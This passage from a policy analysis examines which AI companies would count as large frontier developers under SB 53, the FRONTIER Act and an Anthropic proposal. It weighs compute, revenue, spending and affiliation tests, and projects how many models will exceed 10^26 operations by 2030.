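
The size tests agree about most real frontier companies, although they disagree about the invented developers. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have enough revenue and spending to count as large under the state laws, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal. The tests disagree mainly about young companies with rich investors and some Chinese developers. No public evidence shows that any of these companies has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so for now, whether a law measures revenue or spending probably changes very few companies' duties.

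### Which companies have passed 10^26 operations

At least one model already exceeded SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations when Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025. xAI had released Grok 3 seven months earlier, and Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training it took 4.6×10^26 operations. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had also identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, within one order of magnitude of the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is therefore wrong to claim that no current foundation model meets the threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The article also says that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, but the law would cover none if nobody had trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

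The evidence for other companies is weaker, because many no longer publish the size of their models. For these models, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4×10^25, and if that is an underestimate by the same factor, the true figure is 1.4×10^26. It estimates 1.5×10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but calls this speculative, with a likely range from half to twice the threshold.

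A company's supply of chips is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it used about half of its computing that year for research and training. At the chip speed used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. Half of OpenAI's chips could do that in less than four days, and a tenth of that half could do it in about five weeks. OpenAI has therefore almost certainly passed the threshold, and so has Google, whose DeepMind laboratory was probably the other leader in computing power.

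Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for research, training and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for more than 40 training runs of 10^26 operations, so at least one of the company's runs was very likely that large.

Meta has probably crossed the threshold too. Its Llama 4 Behemoth was at about half the threshold in 2025, with 5.2×10^25 operations, and Meta has since released a new family of models. It is less certain whether Microsoft has crossed it. Microsoft said it trained MAI-1-preview, released in 2025, on about 15,000 H100s, which would need more than six months to perform 10^26 operations.

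The published estimates for Mistral and the Chinese developers are all lower. Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10^25 for Mistral Large 2 and 3.6×10^25 for GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu (now also called Z.ai). Multiplying the number of parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six, gives roughly 3×10^24 for both DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's K2. But these models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be much larger.

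Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July the five most used models on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for developers, all came from Chinese companies. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations creates no duties under the American laws, however many people use it and whatever its developer earns.

### The companies in early December 2026

The table applies the revenue and spending thresholds as if each company had trained a frontier model. A company that has not trained one, or started to, has no duties under these laws, whatever the last three columns show. The alternative test is Anthropic's proposal, which requires either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

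Revenue is for 2025 or the latest full financial year and includes the parent company's revenue. An "(e)" marks an estimate or inference. A blank cell means there is too little public evidence for an answer.

| Company | Model above 10^26? | Revenue ($ billion) | Development spending ($ billion) | $500 million revenue test | Alternative test | FRONTIER Act tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes (e) | 13 (e) | 5 in 2024 and 8 in 2025, compute only (e) | Large | Covered | Very large (e) |
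| Anthropic | Yes (e) | 4.6 | 5.9 in half of 2026, compute only (e) | Large | Covered | Very large (e) |
| Google | Yes (e) | Over 400 | | Large | Covered (e) | Very large (e) |
| Meta | Probably (e) | Over 200 | | Large | Covered (e) | Very large (e) |
| Microsoft | | Over 280 | | Large | Covered (e) | Very large (e) |
| Amazon | | Over 700 | | Large | Covered (e) | Very large (e) |
| xAI | Yes (e) | Over 10 (e) | | Large | Covered (e) | Large or very large (e) |
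| Safe Superintelligence | | About 0 (e) | | Not large (e) | | Lowest (e) |
| Thinking Machines | | | | Not large (e) | | |
| Reflection AI | | | | Not large (e) | | Lowest (e) |
| Mistral | | Under 0.5 (e) | | Not large (e) | | |
| DeepSeek | | | | | | |
| Moonshot | | | | | | |
| Zhipu | | 0.1 (e) | 0.2 in the year to June 2025, compute only | Not large (e) | | |
| Xiaomi | | Over 50 | | Large | | |
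| Alibaba | | Over 130 | | Large | Covered (e) | Large or very large (e) |

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do not report their spending on AI development separately, but each spent more than $60 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in its latest financial year. To reach the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, a company must have spent $10 billion on AI development over three years, which is a small part of such budgets.

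OpenAI has not published accounts, and its revenue figure comes from press reports. OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The $8 billion figure for its research compute in 2025 assumes that its total compute budget that year was a third of the $50 billion planned for 2026, and that half of it went to research.

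Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it sells shares on an American exchange. Denain and Wu had suggested that Anthropic's listing might provide better data on compute spending. The filing gives the company's total computing bill but no separate figure for research.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates Anthropic's spending on research computing by subtracting the cost of serving users from the total. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and serving free users cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion. That remainder also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, some of which is unrelated to building models. An auditor applying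 a spending test would have to separate that unrelated use from model development, but Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool.

This does not affect Anthropic's tier. By this estimate, its research computing cost about $7.1 billion in the first halves of 2025 and 2026 combined. Adding the second half of 2025 and three years of salaries almost certainly brings its development spending above $10 billion.

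### Companies with investors and few sales

The closest real company to B is Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, which had raised about $3 billion by the end of 2025 and had no product. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion and was selling a service for fine-tuning models. Reflection AI, which plans to publish its models' weights, had also raised about $2 billion.

Each of them could afford a frontier model. A training run of 10^26 operations, at $139 million, would cost 5% to 7% of the money each had raised. The full research computing, estimated earlier at $600 million to $1.4 billion, would cost 20% to 70%.

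None would be large under the state laws. The alternative test might not cover them either, because a company with $2 billion would have to spend more than half of that in a single year to exceed $1 billion. The test's spending threshold suits a laboratory with B's budget better than one with a budget of $500 million a year.

The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold is easier to reach, at about $333 million a year for three years. Safe Superintelligence could reach it and still stay in the lowest tier because it has too little revenue, unless interest counts as revenue. At 4%, $3 billion earns $120 million a year, which would pass the $50 million revenue floor in five months. Whether a laboratory needs a safety framework and a yearly audit could therefore depend on how it invests its spare cash.

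A leading AI company can earn a large amount of interest. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026, which is more than twice the states' threshold for a full year.

Zhipu could be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act while the state laws still class it as small. Its revenue of roughly $100 million is far below the states' $500 million threshold but well above the federal floor. At the $216 million a year that Denain and Wu reported, three years of research computing would cost $648 million. Zhipu would reach $1 billion over those three years if it also spent about $117 million a year on staff and everything else.

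### How last year's revenue would have missed Anthropic

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, when Anthropic was already far above the threshold. If the law had taken effect a year earlier, Anthropic would have been in the lower tier throughout 2025. The revenue figures in the table come from Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

| Year in which the duties apply | Anthropic's revenue in the year before | $500 million threshold | $100 million threshold |
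|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $41 million | Not large | Not large |
| 2025 | $386 million | Not large | Large |
| 2026 | $4,585 million | Large | Large |

At the start of 2025 Anthropic was selling at a rate of about $1 billion a year. A run rate like this is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and it can be far higher than the revenue a growing company has actually booked. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's run rate at $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. If it grew by a constant percentage in between, the year's revenue would be:

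revenue = (final rate − initial rate) ÷ ln(final rate ÷ initial rate)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The result is $374 million, close to the $386 million that Anthropic booked. The company's annualized revenue was twice the states' threshold by December, but most of its 2024 revenue came from months when it was much smaller.

The same formula shows how large a company can become before a test based on last year's revenue covers it. The table starts with a company that has exactly $500 million in revenue one year, so it does not count as large the next year, and assumes that it keeps growing at the same rate.

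| Yearly growth in run rate | Run rate at the end of the first year | Run rate a year later, just before it becomes large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 5 times | $1.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 10 times | $1.3 billion | $12.8 billion |

The delay is tolerable for a company that doubles its sales each year, but a company that grows tenfold each year would have annualized sales of about 25 times the threshold by the time the law applied to it. Anthropic's run rate grew more than elevenfold in 2024 and about ninefold in 2025.

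The gap would have included Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company launched the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic already published a safety policy voluntarily, so the public would have lost little. But a more secretive company with the same sales could have released a similar model without publishing any safety plan.

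A spending test would have brought Anthropic under the law earlier. Its operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion, so its operating costs were about $3.4 billion. If at least 30% of those costs went to development, a threshold of $1 billion in yearly development spending would have covered it in 2025.

The FRONTIER Act would also have covered Anthropic sooner than the state laws, even though it requires both revenue and spending. On 1 January 2025, Anthropic's revenue for the previous two years alone was $427 million, more than eight times the Act's revenue floor. It would have counted as a large developer if a quarter of its operating costs in those years went on development.

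A year later Anthropic would have passed the revenue threshold for the highest tier by only $12 million. Its revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 adds up to $5,012 million, and the threshold is $5,000 million. Accounting choices could easily have determined whether it passed. In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic treats at least part of the share they keep as a marketing cost, so its revenue includes money that a company with different contracts might leave out. But the total is recalculated every month under the bill, and Anthropic would have been well above the threshold by February however it counted these sales.

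States could reduce the delay by covering a developer once its revenue for the latest quarter, multiplied by four, passes the threshold. Based on the growth figures in the S-1, Anthropic's revenue in the first three months of 2025 was about $370 million, or $1.5 billion at a yearly rate, so this test would have covered it from April 2025. However, one unusually good quarter could bring in a company whose revenue soon falls again, though requiring two such quarters in a row would make this less likely.

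### How affiliates make a small AI business large

Affiliation can make a developer large before it sells any AI. xAI is the clearest case. When it released Grok 3 in February 2025, it earned much less from AI than Anthropic did. But Musk also controlled the social network X and the rocket company SpaceX, and SB 53 counts the revenue of organisations under common control. If the law had been in force in 2025, revenue from advertising and rocket launches would have made xAI a large developer, while Anthropic would have been a small one.

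SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so xAI's coverage no longer depends on an argument about common control. xAI also has a large source of income unrelated to selling its own models. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page for investors, cites a reported contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's computing power. If the figure is right, the rent would pass the states' yearly threshold in 12 days. Part of the payment would count as development spending for Anthropic, since Anthropic trains models as well as serving customers.

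Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Xiaomi would also be large under the state laws as soon as they trained a frontier model, or at the latest once they had a previous year's revenue to count. This includes Xiaomi even though it mostly sells phones, appliances and cars. An independent start-up with the same researchers and model would have only the basic duties, although its model would be just as dangerous.

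Anthropic's proposal counts only AI revenue, so it would cover Xiaomi only if the company's AI sales or research budget were large enough. The FRONTIER Act counts phone sales as revenue, but Xiaomi would also have to spend $1 billion on AI development to be covered. Spending on driver-assistance software for its cars could count toward that amount.

Whether DeepSeek counts as a large developer under SB 53 depends on the revenue of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls both companies, so the law would add their revenues together. For example, a fund that managed $8 billion and charged 1% a year plus 20% of profits would reach the law's $500 million threshold in a year when its investments returned about 26%. DeepSeek could therefore move in and out of the large developer category as the fund's returns changed, even if its models stayed the same.

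Minority investors' sales do not count toward a developer's size, even when those investors supply most of its money or computing power. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to spend more than $220 billion on the two companies' cloud services. But Anthropic's seven founders expect to direct 50.1% of the votes on key matters after the IPO, and an independent body elects most of the board. If Amazon or Google had controlled Anthropic, the parent's sales would have made Anthropic large from the start, regardless of its own 2024 revenue.

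### Why published counts differ

Five companies appear to qualify as large developers under the state laws: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Xiaomi would bring the total to nine if all four have trained a frontier model.

Brookings estimates that the test covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The range is reasonable, but the list leaves out xAI, which has the best-documented model above the threshold. Hendrix's list for the June draft of the federal bill includes xAI instead of Microsoft.

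*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) names seven models from seven companies, including Mistral and DeepSeek. Sexton uses "frontier" to mean the most capable current models, which is not the legal definition. Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek has published figures showing a model above 10^26 operations, and Mistral would not meet the revenue test either. Sexton wrote in May 2026 that only a handful of models had passed 10^26, but the estimates he cites were about a year old.

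### More models above the threshold by 2030

The number of frontier models is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection combines and extends past trends in spending on the largest training run, chip efficiency and training length, and assumes that computing power will be divided among future models in roughly the same proportions as in the past.

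The median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. Grok 3's training compute was 4.6 times the threshold in early 2025. Five years of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to about 9,500 times the threshold, so even models far behind the leaders would cross it.

If investment stalls and only one or two developers keep up, Epoch AI expects about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads to more companies, it expects about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. Epoch AI leaves out unannounced models and counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one.

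The forecast is hard to check. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations, as the largest known training run, although the projected trend put the largest run at about 4×10^27 by then. Growth may have slowed, but given how much computing power companies have bought, it is more likely that developers have stopped disclosing the size of their largest runs.

Maldonado warns in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. But one developer can train many models and has to write only one safety framework. If five to nine developers account for about 30 models at the start of 2027, each has trained three to six on average. At that ratio, 200 models would mean roughly 35 to 60 developers.

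With 50 frontier developers, revenue and spending tests would matter much more than they do now. In late 2026, almost every company with a known frontier model is large by any measure, so the compute threshold mostly determines which companies are covered. Among 50 developers, the revenue or spending threshold would determine which had to publish a framework and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. Many of the newcomers would probably look more like Zhipu or Safe Superintelligence than like Google.

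The EU has no such second filter for its systemic-risk duties, and its compute threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. A small developer of one of these models will have the same basic duties as OpenAI unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts that many such models pose no systemic risk.

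Legislators could instead tie the compute threshold to the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of regulated developers small without a test of revenue or spending. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. However, developers would need to know the size of a competitor's secret training run, and the law would stop covering a model when a larger one appeared, even if the first model was as dangerous as before.

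Keeping the compute threshold at 10^26 avoids this problem but makes coverage depend more on the other tests. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a run of that size would cost about $14 million instead of $139 million. The developer's total spending on research computing would fall in proportion, to between $60 million and $140 million. That is less than a sixth of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold, which officials could raise but not lower.
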